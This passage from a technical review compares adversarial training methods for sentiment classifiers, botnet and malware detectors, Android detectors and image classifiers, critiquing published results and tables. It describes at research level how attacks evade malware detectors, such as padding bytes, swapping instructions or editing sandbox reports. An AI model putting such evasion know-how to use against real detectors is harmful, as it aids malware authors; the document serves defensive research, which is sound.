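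Three members of the team behind the three-domain study later tested this on a larger scale in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). They showed 378 people a selection from more than 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by nine attacks that replace words. Participants' labels differed from the original label for 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the unaltered ones. Participants suspected that a computer had changed 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones.

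| Texts | Labelled as the original | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.78% | 21.43% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% |

TextFooler preserved the sentiment of most reviews, at a rate not significantly different from that for unaltered texts. PWWS did worse, and participants read one in four of its texts differently from the official label. This also affects robust accuracy, because adversarial training and testing both keep the original label. If a synonym turns a negative review into a positive one, a model that classifies it as positive is marked wrong even though its answer matches how human readers see the review.

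The suspicion figures matter less for a detector. The questionnaire told participants that a program had altered some of the texts, and half the texts in its first part were altered, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone scrolling through a website. Whether suspicion spoils an attack also depends on the attack's purpose. A phishing email may fail if its English is strange, because it has to fool the reader, but an abusive tweet is still abusive. The survey covered only sentiment in English texts of up to 50 words, so it did not measure how many of the altered tweets remained offensive.

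The text experiment is therefore a poor test of whether realism helps, because a person could type either of the edits it compares, synonyms or misspellings, and both have flaws. In the experiment, training on synonyms made a model more robust to synonym attacks than training on misspellings did.

### Botnet detectors trained on impossible traffic

The botnet detectors work on numerical summaries of network traffic, such as the number of bytes sent through each port. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network for each of three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, on the public CTU-13 dataset. Under 1% of the examples are botnet traffic.

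Many of these numbers depend on one another. For example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections multiplied by the average bytes per connection. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) designed an attack that respects these dependencies. Like PGD, it follows the neural network's gradient, but when it changes one number, it adjusts the related ones to match, so that real traffic could have produced the result. In their experiments, an attacker could make malicious traffic pass as harmless by adding 12 network connections.

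Ordinary PGD changes every feature without accounting for how it depends on the others. When Dyrmishi and colleagues checked the examples against the known dependencies, all of the FENCE examples satisfied them and none of the PGD examples did. Both attacks had the same limit on total distance and took five steps per example during training, while FENCE took 100 steps in the final test. AUC again measures how well a detector ranks malicious examples above harmless ones.

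| Botnet | Trained on | AUC on ordinary traffic | Robust accuracy, FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | ordinary traffic | 97.54% | 0% |
| | PGD | 97.30% | 100% |
| | FENCE | 96.61% | 100% |
| Rbot | ordinary traffic | 63.52% | 84.85% |
| | PGD | 63.52% | 100% |
| | FENCE | 59.64% | 100% |
| Virut | ordinary traffic | 79.96% | 70.84% |
| | PGD | 78.75% | 100% |
| | FENCE | 71.91% | 100% |

These figures are from the paper's results table. The discussion gives slightly different ones, 96% for PGD and 95.30% for FENCE in one place and 99.70% in another, without explaining the discrepancy. By any of these figures, PGD protected the detectors as well as FENCE did. PGD training also reduced their ordinary performance less. On Virut, it lowered AUC by 1.2 points, compared with 8 points for FENCE training.

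The most convincing explanation is that both attacks exploit the same weakness. FENCE makes large changes to only two features, and the one it changes most is the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. PGD changes every feature it is allowed to, most of them slightly, but it also changes this one most. A network that learns to rely less on that number should resist either attack, whether or not the rest of each training example is realistic. FENCE is also the realistic attack most similar to its synthetic counterpart, since both use gradients of the same kind of network and keep their changes within the same distance limit.

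The perfect scores need some caution, because Dyrmishi and colleagues report AUC for these detectors and not the false positive rate. Suppose a detector catches every botnet example while flagging a share $f$ of harmless traffic. The remaining $1-f$ of harmless traffic then scores lower than every botnet example, which means that

$$\text{AUC} \ge 1-f.$$

With an AUC of 63.52%, $f$ must be at least 36.48%. Either the Rbot detector flags more than a third of harmless traffic, or the 100% covers only botnet examples that it caught before the attack. The second explanation fits the paper, which describes an attacker who starts from correctly classified examples. Either way, the Rbot detector would be of little practical use.

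A high AUC does not show that a detector is accurate either. *TabularBench* (2024), a later benchmark that includes CTU botnet data, lists an adversarially trained network with an AUC of 0.976 and an accuracy of 0.7%, because it flagged nearly all traffic as botnet traffic. Other networks in the benchmark kept both their detection rate and precision after adversarial training, so the outcome depends heavily on the model.

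### Windows malware

For Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, on 17,584 programs, half of them malicious. Each program was represented by 24,222 features, such as header fields, imported functions and byte frequencies. Half of the harmless programs were packed (compressed or encrypted) so that the forest would not learn to treat packing as a sign of malware.

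The realistic attack, AIMED, evolves variants of a malicious file and runs them in a sandbox to check that they still work. MoEvA2 is also an evolutionary search, but it works on feature lists and never builds a file. It can take into account rules the researchers write, such as one that the number of imported functions marked as present cannot exceed the total number of imports. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran MoEvA2 with and without these rules. All of its examples satisfied the rules when it used them, compared with 2% when it did not and none of PGD's examples.

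They applied each attack to the same 1,500 malicious files, added the results to the training data and retrained the forest.

| Retrained on | Accuracy on ordinary files | Robust accuracy, AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

The apparent gain from PGD is about six files in a test set of roughly a thousand. Raising the number of synthetic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 changed nothing.

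MoEvA2's failure is more informative than PGD's. In the PDF experiments, Tong and colleagues had made feature-space training effective by adding one piece of domain knowledge, the list of features that malware needs. MoEvA2's rules are also domain knowledge, but they did not help at all. One difference is that the PDF rule prevented the search from making malware look harmless by deleting its essential parts, while MoEvA2 mostly changed byte frequencies, probably because the rules for those are easiest to satisfy. AIMED changed byte frequencies too, but it also changed many features that record imported functions. MoEvA2 did not save much time either, since each example took about 80% as long as one from AIMED.

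PGD had a disadvantage unrelated to realism. It needs a gradient, which a random forest doesn't have, so Dyrmishi and colleagues computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network and used them to retrain the forest. Some of these examples may never have fooled the forest, and a model learns little from examples it already classifies correctly. MoEvA2 doesn't need a gradient, so this problem cannot explain why it also failed.

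The 95.24% after AIMED training may overstate the benefit of realistic training. AIMED changed 266 features in every example. A decision tree can split on one feature, so the forest could have learned to recognise traces of AIMED without getting better at recognising disguised malware in general. Testing it on a second realistic attack would have helped show whether this happened, but Dyrmishi and colleagues ran such a test only for text classifiers.

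*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) gives some independent evidence on both points. Retraining its malware detectors on feature-space attacks did not make them highly robust to attacks on real files, which agrees with the result for PGD and MoEvA2. But retraining on one attack that alters real files did not always protect a detector from another.

### Direction and aggressiveness

To explain why the three domains came out so differently, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks move an input. Let $x$ be the original, $\hat{x}_s$ the version made by the synthetic attack and $\hat{x}_r$ the version made by the realistic one. The cosine similarity of the two movements is

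$$\cos = \frac{(\hat{x}_s - x)\cdot(\hat{x}_r - x)}{\lVert \hat{x}_s - x\rVert\ \lVert \hat{x}_r - x\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if both attacks move the input in the same direction and 0 if they move it at right angles to each other.

The second measure, aggressiveness, is how far an attack moves the input:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

$D$ is the straight-line distance, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered example of the attacker's target class that the model classifies correctly. For malware, a value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the file by half the distance to the nearest harmless program that the model classifies correctly. Dividing by this distance is meant to make values from different domains comparable. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured both distances in the model's last hidden layer, the numbers from which it makes its final decision.

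| Data | Synthetic attack | Cosine similarity to realistic attack | Aggressiveness, synthetic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection from synthetic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Neris | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | full |
| Rbot | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | full |
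| Virut | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | full |
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | none |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | none |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that synthetic examples help only if they change the same features as the realistic attack and move inputs in the same direction and about as far. This is plausible and fits the two-feature detector, which remained vulnerable to an attacker who added more strings than the training examples had.

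But the measurements separate only malware from the rest. They do not explain why synthetic training worked fully for botnets and partially for text. The two attacks on tweets match almost perfectly on both measures, yet DeepWordBug training closed only about a quarter of the gap. On Neris the directions match slightly less well and FENCE moves examples four times as far as PGD, yet protection was complete. (Dyrmishi and colleagues call 0.12 and 0.49 similar because the difference between them is small.)

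For text, they add another explanation, that TextFooler's examples are spread over a larger region than DeepWordBug's. They measured spread as the sum of the distances from an attack's examples to their centre. This sum was 71.7% larger for TextFooler on positive film reviews, but only 6% larger on inoffensive tweets. The sum also grows with the number of successful examples, however they are spread.

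The high similarity for text may come partly from the two-class model itself. Its last hidden layer largely separates texts by class, so two attacks that both flip the class tend to move a text in much the same direction in that layer, however they change the words.

AIMED's average aggressiveness of 42.26 is even less reliable. The published table lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. The MoEvA2 figure must be wrong, because about 1,500 non-negative values averaging 0.02 cannot have a standard deviation above 1. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that repeats the study, lists 629.34 as AIMED's standard deviation.

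With that correction, AIMED's standard deviation is about 15 times its average, which suggests that a few files account for most of the average. Seven files out of 1,500 with values around 9,000, and all the others near zero, would give roughly these figures. Values this large can arise when a malicious file has almost the same features as some harmless program, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. AIMED probably does move files further than PGD does, since its largest absolute distances were also much greater, but the average of 42.26 doesn't show how much further it typically moves them, and a median would have been more useful.

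The direction similarities for malware are also odd. PGD and both versions of MoEvA2 have the same average similarity to AIMED (0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.17), even though PGD changes nearly every feature and MoEvA2 changes only byte frequencies. A few features with very large values might be determining all three results.

Even with perfect measurements, three domains could not establish a general rule. The model, the features and the hardening method all change with the domain, so any of them might explain the differences. The blog post *From Testing to Defenses* acknowledges that the results may not carry over to other models or methods, even within the same domain. The explanation also came after the results. Dyrmishi mentions trying other measures, including distribution-shift detectors and the shape of the loss, but they gave nothing meaningful and the study left them out.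 With several candidate measures and only three outcomes to explain, one could easily fit by chance.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' strongest claim about quantity is that if synthetic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will, whatever the computing budget. Their evidence is a fourfold increase for text and malware, which is far short of the number of PGD examples they could have generated in the computing time AIMED took. They also say that distance matters more than quantity, but they varied distance very little. Raising PGD's limit above 0.1 did not move its malware examples any further, and Dyrmishi and colleagues report no training on synthetic examples that moved as far as AIMED's.

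The future work they propose would be a much better test. It would use a small set of known realistic examples to guide a low-compute synthetic attack, either by learning the domain's rules from the examples or by rewarding the attack for matching their direction and distance. A researcher could then vary direction and distance separately on one detector while keeping the features and hardening method fixed.

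## Windows malware detectors trained on attacks that keep the program working

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a Windows detector on working malware but tested it only against the attack used in training. In one of two larger studies, a team retrained a commercial antivirus model until newly trained attackers almost never evaded it. In the other, researchers trained detectors on several attacks, including one that breaks the program, and tested every detector against three attacks that keep it working.

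### An antivirus model that reads sandbox reports

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, studied a model from a well-known commercial antivirus product. A sandbox runs each program for 150 seconds and records what it does, and the model's only input is a summary of the recording. The summary has 13 categories, which cover the files and registry keys (Windows settings) that the program touched, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up.

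The training method, AutoRobust, starts from a list of changes that an attacker could cause in such a report without breaking the malware. Attackers can add entries to every category, since a program can always do extra things. They can also replace entries, for example by renaming a file, except in the list of system functions, where a replacement might break the program. AutoRobust does not allow removing entries, because that would mean rewriting the source code. When a file name changes in one category, AutoRobust changes it everywhere else in the report.

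A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, then attacks the model using only these changes. At each step it picks a type of change, a category and a kind of text to insert, and it earns a reward when the model's malware score falls. It moves on to the next report once the model classifies the current one as harmless or the agent runs out of changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then add the altered reports to the training data, labeled as malware, retrain the model on the mixture and start a new agent from scratch. They repeated this process 15 times, using new agents because the old ones often failed against the retrained model, while new ones could find other ways past it with the same list of changes.

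The final test used a newly trained agent and reports that neither the agent nor the model had seen. It compared AutoRobust with ordinary training and with adversarial training on gradient-based perturbations, once for a model that separates malware from harmless programs and once for a model that names the malware family.

| Task | Training | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on ordinary reports |
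|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| | gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Malware family | ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| | gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

These limits are generous, since an average report has only about 1,000 entries, and ten changes were often enough to fool the original model. Gradient-based training made almost no difference. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues think its perturbations mostly lead to reports that no program could produce, or that no attacker would want. They do not state how large the perturbations were, so a different size might have worked better.

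After AutoRobust training, the model that classifies malware by family based its decisions mainly on system functions, the only category in which the agent could not replace anything. The model that separates malware from harmless programs relied less on files and more on registry keys, system functions and commands than it had before. AutoRobust seems to have shifted both models toward features like the conserved ones Tong and colleagues identified in PDFs.

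Still, the test favoured AutoRobust, because the final attacker, though new, was the same kind of agent with the same list of changes as the attackers in training. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran no other attack. Their malware also came from only three families, chosen because they show their malicious behaviour without a network connection. A model could do well by memorising whatever the agent cannot remove from those three. The false positive rate is unclear. About a third of the programs were harmless, so if the test set had the same mix and every error was a false alarm, an accuracy of 99.1% would mean flagging 2.7% of harmless programs.

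### What the p-robustness theorem guarantees

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theorem. They call a model $p$-robust if it withstands an attacker with a given list of changes with probability $p$. Let the attacker's reward $R$ be 1 if it evades the model within the allowed number of steps and 0 if it does not, and let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy, the strategy that earns the highest average reward. Then

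$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] = 1\cdot P(\text{evasion}) + 0\cdot P(\text{detection}) = 1-p.$$

A model is $p$-robust exactly when the best possible attacker earns an average reward of $1-p$. This is close to a definition, because the average of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. It is useful mainly because it lets a reinforcement-learning agent estimate robustness for any model and any list of changes.

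The difficulty is that nobody has the optimal attacker. Training produces some policy $\hat\pi$, which can only do as well or worse:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[R] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] = 1-p.$$

The measured success rate is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, and a rate of 0.0% means only that this agent failed. The table contains a small sign that the agents were not optimal. An attacker allowed 2,000 changes can stop after 1,000, so an optimal attacker cannot do worse with the higher limit. Yet when the limit rose from 1,000 to 2,000, success against the undefended family classifier fell from 100% to 99.8%, and the average probability that the classifier gave to the correct family at the end of an attack rose from 0.11 to 0.25.

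The result also applies only to the listed changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ruled out replacing system functions, but *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives swapping one such function for an equivalent as its example of what an attacker might do. A model that relies on system functions could be especially vulnerable to this swap.

### Altering reports instead of programs

AutoRobust never built any altered malware during training. Doing so would have required a new sandbox run after every change. With $m$ changes per round and $i$ rounds, the time in hours is

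$$T = m\cdot i\cdot \frac{150}{3600}.$$

Fifteen rounds of 50,000 to 200,000 changes each would take 31,250 to 125,000 hours. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimate an average of seven years on their equipment, whereas editing the reports directly took 45 hours.

To check that the edits were possible, they modified the sandbox's monitoring software to make the same changes while malware ran, and confirmed by hand on a few programs that the malicious behaviour survived. A real attacker would have a harder time because he has to package all his changes into a new program before testing any of them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues see an advantage for defenders, who only need the features that working malware would have, while attackers have to produce the malware itself.

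That puts AutoRobust between the two kinds of training. It edits the model's input, as synthetic methods do, but every edit follows a rule about what programs can do. MoEvA2's examples also followed rules, but those rules only kept the features consistent with one another, and the examples were not useful in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. AutoRobust's agent, by contrast, made the same changes that the final attacker would use.

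### Detectors that read raw bytes

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) altered the programs themselves. Their main detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's bytes without running it. They started with a version trained on Windows programs from 2020 for an earlier study, then trained it further with attacked files making up half of each batch.

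The experiments used three attacks that keep a program working. IPR replaces instructions with equivalent ones, Disp moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and Kreuk adds bytes at the end of the file. All three use the detector's gradient to choose the changes that most lower its score. Disp and Kreuk can enlarge the file only up to a set limit, between 1% and 5%.

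The researchers also wanted to know how much of the benefit came from the optimised bytes. They built Greedy, which finds the bytes that influence the detector most, anywhere in the file, and overwrites them with the values that mislead it most, but the resulting program doesn't work. For comparison, they trained detectors on files with the IPR and Disp changes applied at random, and on files with random bytes added at the end. These files still work, but the changes are not optimised against the detector.

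The table gives attack success rates after one full pass through the training data. Lucas and colleagues ran each attack five times on the same 100 malicious files, and counted an attack as successful only if the file's score fell below the threshold at which the detector flags 0.1% of harmless files. The last column gives the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught at that threshold.

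| Trained on | Disp attack | IPR attack | Kreuk attack | Ordinary malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary files only | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| random Disp changes | 78% | 28% | 80% | 95% |
| Greedy (broken files) | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |
| Disp | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| IPR | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Kreuk | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| Disp, IPR and Kreuk together | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

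The Disp and IPR rows are averages over several training set-ups. With the best set-up for each attack, training on that attack cut its success rate to 5% for Disp and 6% for IPR. Training on Kreuk never cut that attack's success rate below 30%.

Training on all three attacks together came close to the best result for each, even though it included only a third as many examples of each one. It worked better against Kreuk than training on Kreuk alone, probably because Disp training also helps against Kreuk. However, the detector missed about 9% of ordinary malware instead of 4%.

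This detector also did better against attacks it had not been trained on. Lucas and colleagues tested it with a separate set of tools that, among other things, rename or add sections of a file. It classified 49% of the altered files correctly, compared with 23% for the original detector, but about half still got through. The tools also sometimes broke the programs they altered.

### Broken files against working ones

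Training on random changes did very little to protect the detectors. Random Disp changes cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 78%, random added bytes cut Kreuk's from 84% to 79%, and random IPR changes left IPR's at 26%. Using training files that still worked was therefore not enough to protect the detectors. Random changes didn't save much computing either, because optimised Disp and Kreuk files took at most 20% longer to make, and optimised IPR files were nearly four times faster to make.

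Training on Greedy's broken files protected the detector better than training on random Disp changes against all three attacks, although the four-point gain against IPR is small for a test on 100 files. At least for this detector, adapting the training examples to the detector's weaknesses mattered more than keeping the programs working.

The comparison between training on Greedy and training on Kreuk is the study's closest thing to a fair test of realism. Both attacks choose their bytes in much the same way, and both could change 1% of the file in these training runs. The main difference is that Kreuk puts its bytes where they don't break the program, while Greedy overwrites the bytes that most influence the detector. The two trained detectors did about equally well against Disp, which neither had trained on, at 66% and 67% (lower is better). Against IPR, the Kreuk-trained detector did somewhat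 better, at 16% compared with 22%. Its lead was much larger against Kreuk, but it had trained on that attack.

Greedy training did clearly worse on ordinary malware. The resulting detector missed 14%, compared with 10% after Kreuk training and 4% before any hardening. Lucas and colleagues suspect this is because broken files look least like real ones, and they advise against Greedy for this reason.

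However, training on working files can damage a detector even more. Training on Kreuk files with up to 5% added bytes, as well as smaller amounts, produced a detector that caught only 17% of ordinary malware, and all three attacks succeeded against it 94% of the time. Greedy training with limits of 3% and 5% also made the attacks more successful. In the two-feature example, a larger limit ruined the detector because the perturbations went outside the range of possible malware. The Kreuk files were all possible malware, so even a realistic attack can be too strong for training.

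Training on small changes protected well against larger ones. A detector trained on Disp files with at most 1% added content missed 20% of Disp attacks that could add up to 5%, and including the larger attacks in training lowered this only to 16%. This result is more encouraging than the two-feature example and suggests that, for Disp, training on changes as large as the attacker's matters less than Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded.

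### The cost of training on working programs

IPR originally took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One pass through the training data needs 55,000 batches with four attacked files each, so it would have taken about 31 years.

Lucas and colleagues reduced the computing time partly by stopping the attacks early. An attack normally goes through a program up to 200 times looking for changes, but the first few passes produce most of the effect. Training on Disp files after a single pass cut the success of the full attack from 90% to 30%. Ten passes cut it to 9% but took more than three times as long per file. The researchers also fixed some slow cases in the code, and brought IPR with five passes down from 2,116 to 132 seconds per file. At that rate, 220,000 files still take 336 days of computing. They spread the work over more than 140 workers on thirteen servers, so processing the full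 dataset once took between one and ten days, depending on the attack.

Stopping the training early would save time, but the Disp-trained detectors would miss more ordinary malware. Most of the robustness appeared within the first 10,000 batches. At that point these detectors caught only 90% of ordinary malware, compared with 95% at the end. Much of the remaining training went into recovering the ability to detect ordinary malware that the early training had reduced.

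*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a 2024 follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, also addresses computing time. They describe Greedy training as faster but far less effective, which fits the table. They also note that testing a hardened detector takes a lot of computation because it requires many new attacked files. They propose proxy measures for robustness, which could identify the most robust detector in a pool using about 20% to 50% of the computation otherwise needed. This would save a good deal of time for a developer comparing dozens of training set-ups, as the 2023 study did.

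### When one working attack prepares a detector for another

Training a detector on one of the three Windows attacks protected it against the others to varying degrees. Disp training cut IPR's success rate from 26% to 15%, but IPR training barely changed Disp's. Disp and Kreuk training each helped against the other attack, which Lucas and colleagues attribute to both attacks optimising whole blocks of bytes. They conclude that using a training attack that works like the expected attack matters more than making each example as strong as possible.

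The Android study *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) supports this with simpler attacks. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows which features a detector uses but cannot query it, so the attacks make the same kinds of changes whatever the detector. One attack hides suspicious function calls in an app's code, another encrypts text in the code, and another hides the permissions the app requests. The researchers retrained each detector on altered versions of 40 malicious apps and tested it on 100 others. The table shows the share of altered apps caught by Drebin, a linear detector, and by a neural network that uses the same features.

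| Detector | Tested on | No retraining | Retrained on hidden calls | Retrained on encrypted text | Retrained on hidden permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | hidden calls | 65% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| | encrypted text | 80% | 84% | 90% | 89% |
| | hidden permissions | 42% | 75% | 51% | 88% |
| Neural network | hidden calls | 76% | 82% | 82% | 86% |
| | encrypted text | 85% | 85% | 85% | 87% |
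| | hidden permissions | 58% | 51% | 51% | 77% |

Retraining on hidden permissions helped in every test, but retraining the neural network on either code attack made it worse at catching apps with hidden permissions. This is probably because both detectors give permissions a lot of weight, while encrypting text often changes nothing they record, so they learn little from retraining on it.

Protection carried over best between attacks that change the same part of an app. Training on the original permission attack or on a second version, which hides a random selection of permissions, gave almost the same protection against both. The same happened with a third detector, MaMaDroid, which analyzes how an app's functions call one another. It initially caught none of the apps altered by two attacks that rearrange this structure. After retraining on either attack, it caught 79% of the apps from the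 first and 96% from the second.

Differences of a few points mean little here because the test set is small and the figures in the paper's text and tables differ, by as much as 11 points in one case (88% and 77% for the neural network retrained on hidden permissions).

The researchers also retrained the detectors on two synthetic attacks, one of them the feature search that Tong and colleagues had used on PDFs. After this retraining, MaMaDroid still caught 0%. Drebin's detection of hidden permissions rose only from 42% to 53%, and the neural network's fell from 61% to 50%. But the researchers used the plain version of the search, without holding conserved features fixed, a change that had helped the structure-based PDF detectors.

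Training on blind, unoptimised changes gave good protection on Android and almost none in the study by Lucas and colleagues, probably because the tests differed. The Android attackers did not optimise their changes either, so the retrained detectors were tested on the same sort of file they had trained on. The Windows attackers used the detector's gradient to find changes that random sampling would rarely produce.

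### Detectors that permitted changes cannot fool

All of this training depends on finding good attacks. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes to do without such attacks by choosing the features and the model so that no permitted change can help the attacker.

Write $P \preceq P'$ if permitted changes can turn program $P$ into $P'$. Suppose that such changes can only raise the features and never lower them, so that $\varphi(P) \le \varphi(P')$, and that the detector's score $f$ is monotonic. Then

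$$P \preceq P' \ \Rightarrow\ \varphi(P) \le \varphi(P') \ \Rightarrow\ f(\varphi(P)) \le f(\varphi(P')).$$

If the detector flags the original, it also flags every altered version, however many changes the attacker makes. This guarantee still depends on having the right list of changes but, unlike $p$-robustness, does not depend on finding the optimal attacker.

The researchers hand-picked 40 features whose values are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in a file and the number of functions it imports. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, and ran eight attacks on 200 malware files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. A file counts against the detector if any of the eight attacks succeeds. The table shows the results for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, with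 and without the monotonicity requirement.

| Features | Model | AUC on ordinary files | Files that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| | monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| | monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER without features that the attacks lowered | boosted trees | 93.8% | 100% |
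| | monotonic boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |

A monotonic model doesn't protect against an attacker who can lower its features. Many EMBER features are proportions, such as how often each byte occurs, and adding other bytes lowers them. The guarantee holds with the hand-picked features, but the detector's AUC is only 76.2%, so it is poor at telling malware from harmless programs. Most of the protection in these tests came from the features, since ordinary boosted trees with the same 40 features stopped nearly all the attacks. These trees also had a much higher AUC, but they have no guarantee, and a stronger attacker might evade them.

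The paper also proves a converse, that a robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one on suitably processed features with no loss of performance. In principle, then, making a detector robust by design need not reduce its accuracy. But the proof builds the processed features from an existing robust detector, so it provides no method for finding one.

The researchers' attempt to learn such features is called ERDALT. It puts a linear layer $L$ in front of a monotonic neural network. Each permitted change $i$ adds some vector $\delta_i$ to the features, and training pushes the layer towards $L(\delta_i) \ge 0$ for all of them. Because the layer is linear, a series of changes gives

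$$L(\varphi(P')) = L(\varphi(P)) + \sum_i L(\delta_i) \ge L(\varphi(P)),$$

and the monotonic network can then only raise its score. If an attacker swaps one function for an equivalent, for example, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one. The layer can learn to add the two counts together, and the swap no longer has any effect.

This works only if training includes every possible $\delta_i$ and if a given change has the same effect on the features of every program. The side-effect features that Pierazzi and colleagues described make the second condition doubtful. In practice, ERDALT learns from examples of attacks, as adversarial training does, and it is presented without a certificate. It stopped every attack on 96.0% of the files and had an AUC of 93.0%. Adversarial training of boosted trees on the same number of attacked files stopped every attack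 on about 95% and had an AUC of 97.6%, so adversarial training is the better choice on these figures. All the attacks came from the same software package, and neither method was tested against a new kind of attack.

The researchers plan to adapt ERDALT to reports of what a program does when it runs, the kind of input AutoRobust was built for. Under AutoRobust's list of changes, an attacker can add system functions to a report but cannot remove or change those already there. A monotonic detector that used only the system functions would therefore withstand every listed change without adversarial training. However, it could not use the report's other twelve categories, and an attacker could still evade it by replacing one function with an equivalent.

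## Image classifiers trained on pixel noise and attacked with physical patches

Malware authors can edit the file that a detector reads, but someone attacking an image classifier usually cannot edit the image and can only change the scene in front of the camera, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or wearing unusual glasses. Most adversarial training for images still uses pixel noise, a small change to every pixel that PGD optimises against the model.

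### Small changes everywhere and large changes in one place

Researchers limit the size of a change $\delta$ with a norm, and different norms permit very different attacks:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_0 = \text{number of pixels changed}.$$

In a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 255, changing every pixel by 8 gives an $L_\infty$ norm of 8 and an $L_1$ norm of 8,192. A sticker of 7 × 7 pixels that changes each pixel it covers by 167 has almost the same $L_1$ norm, 8,183, but its $L_\infty$ norm is 167. Training on $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8 therefore includes no examples like the sticker.

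Raising the $L_\infty$ limit to 167 would include the sticker, but it would also let the attack repaint nearly the whole image, and training fails at much lower limits. The natural constraint for a sticker is a bound on the $L_0$ norm, with the changed pixels required to be adjacent.

### Glasses, stickers and rectangles

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether training image classifiers on pixel noise protects them against physical attacks. It mostly failed, although feature-space training had often stopped real attacks in the PDF experiments, which two of the three had worked on.

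The face classifier recognised ten people and was right on 98.94% of ordinary photos. The attacker added glasses whose frames covered 6.5% of the image and optimised their colours to fool the classifier. The most robust PGD-trained version was right less than 40% of the time against strong attacks, and its accuracy on ordinary photos fell below 70%.

The other classifier sorted road signs into 16 types, and the attacker put optimised stickers on 40 stop signs. Wu and colleagues also tried randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. The table shows the best version of each method under the strongest sticker attack.

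| Training | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 98.69% | 25% |
| PGD noise | 96.95% | 42.5% |
| randomized smoothing | 98.22% | 62.5% |
| rectangles, full search | 92.51% | 90.5% |
| rectangles, faster search | 95.82% | 84% |

The PGD training did work against noise of up to 8 per pixel, raising accuracy from 0% to 74% for faces and from 25% to 87% for signs. Wu and colleagues concluded that the noise was a poor match for the physical attacks.

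The alternative to training on pixel noise was to train on images with adversarial rectangles. For each training image, the attack slides a grey rectangle across the picture to find where it raises the loss most, because running PGD at every possible position would take far longer. It then runs PGD inside the rectangle there, with a very high limit on the change per pixel. A faster version tries only the few positions where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels.

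The rectangle is a synthetic perturbation by the definitions used here, because it doesn't look like a pair of glasses and nobody checked that it could be printed or attached to a face. But like the physical attacks, it makes a large change to a small connected area, and training on it protected the face classifier far better against glasses than PGD training did. The rectangle-trained models also resisted triangles and a heart-shaped patch. As with the conserved features in PDFs, synthetic training became much more useful when it incorporated one fact about the attacker's limits.

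A third attack places a square patch at a random position to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer. The table shows accuracy for different patch sizes.

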